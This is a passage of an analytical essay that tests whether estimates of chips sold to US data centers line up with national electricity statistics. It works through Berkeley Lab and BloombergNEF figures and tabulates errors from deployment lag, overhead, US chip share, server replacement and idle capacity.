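*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts AI's power use in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts worldwide, with a large share in the United States. Every row of the table agrees with that estimate.

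### National electricity totals

Official statistics seem to offer a more independent check. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that US data centers of all kinds used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024. That is 4.7% of the country's electricity, or 22 gigawatts on average. In July 2026, BloombergNEF put the current share at 5.9%, according to TechNews' *美國資料中心需求上修至 194 GW，2035 年將占全國 20% 用電* (2026). If national consumption hadn't changed, that would be about 28 gigawatts.

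The US Energy Information Administration estimates that servers alone used 7% of the commercial sector's electricity in 2025, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026). This figure excludes cooling and covers only one sector, so it can't be compared directly with the other two percentages.

Chips sold in one quarter add little to total US electricity use. Once switched on, the 2.8 gigawatts' worth of US chips from the last quarter of 2025 would draw perhaps 2 to 3.3 gigawatts on average, or 0.4% to 0.7% of US electricity, including cooling and allowing for idle time. To detect that these chips were still off, an analyst would need to know other data centers' power use to within about 2 gigawatts.

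The national figures are also partly based on chip shipments, so comparing them with chip sales is partly circular. The Berkeley researchers define the installed base as servers that are switched on, but they calculate it from annual shipments and an average lifetime, so a server still in a warehouse could add to their estimate of electricity use. They revised their earlier estimates slightly downward, partly because reported GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024 had fallen. Walton's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF's forecast of about 118 gigawatts of US data center demand by 2030 also comes from a model that starts from chips.

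The shipment data are uncertain too. Smith and colleagues use a count of just over 7 million AI accelerators in 2024, 73% of which, or about 5.1 million, were GPUs. That is more than the 4 million Hoppers that Nvidia said it had shipped outside China in about three years. The count probably includes smaller GPUs that Epoch AI leaves out, so applying an H100's wattage to every GPU in it would greatly overstate the power needed.

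### Errors larger than the lag

The chips sold to US data centers by the end of 2025 would need about 14 gigawatts of IT power. The following table compares the effect of a one-quarter lag with errors in the other inputs:

| Input | Range | Difference in US power |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment lag | None to one quarter | 2.8 GW |
| Overhead factor | 1.00 to 1.35 | 4.3 GW |
| US share of chips | 62% to 78% | 3.4 GW |
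| Power freed by replacing old servers in a year | None to all of it | Up to 3.8 GW |
| Capacity not drawn on average | 20% to 40% | 2.8–5.6 GW |

The range for the overhead factor doesn't include error in the server wattage. Confusing IT power with a facility's total power, which is typically 20% to 50% higher, would add more error.

Kakashii gave no source for the 65% to 70% US share in the quoted text. Nvidia's revenue by customer headquarters isn't a reliable substitute, because its US share fell from 78% to 62% in one quarter of 2026. The location of custom chips such as Google's TPUs is even less certain. The Berkeley researchers' data supplier assigns all of them to the United States, although Google also rents out TPUs in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Smith and colleagues found no data on how many are abroad.

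New chips can also use power that older equipment no longer needs. The Berkeley researchers assume that an ordinary server lasts 5.7 years, so operators replace about a sixth of them each year. If AI chips replaced equipment using about a sixth of the 22 gigawatts, that would free up to 3.8 gigawatts without any new data centers. The real figure is probably much lower, because companies still need ordinary servers and many older halls can't cool the newest racks. But even a small amount of reuse would mean that some chips that appear to lack power are already running.

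Figures for contracted power can also miss chips that are running. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers use only about 50% of their grid connection capacity on average, because operators keep spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. An average draw of 22 gigawatts therefore corresponds to about 44 gigawatts of connections. If average use rose from 50% to 57%, data centers could draw another 3 gigawatts without new connections.

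Low electricity use can also mean that installed chips are sitting idle. The Berkeley researchers assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. In their forecast for 2030, raising that to 30% and assuming busier servers for answering users' requests increases total data center electricity use by about 21%, with the same equipment installed. An analyst who estimated the number of installed chips from electricity use could easily mistake a month of light use for a backlog of uninstalled chips.

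Even the power a data center draws is only loosely related to the work its chips do. Nvidia says that as little as 60% of that power goes to AI work and that failures and restarts consume 10% (Cawley, 2026, *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*).

Nvidia is better placed than outsiders to make the comparison. In September 2026, Huang said the company tracks "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell" in the world, according to The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*. By matching those records with its shipments, Nvidia could compare chips with power at individual sites and avoid many of the errors in national totals.
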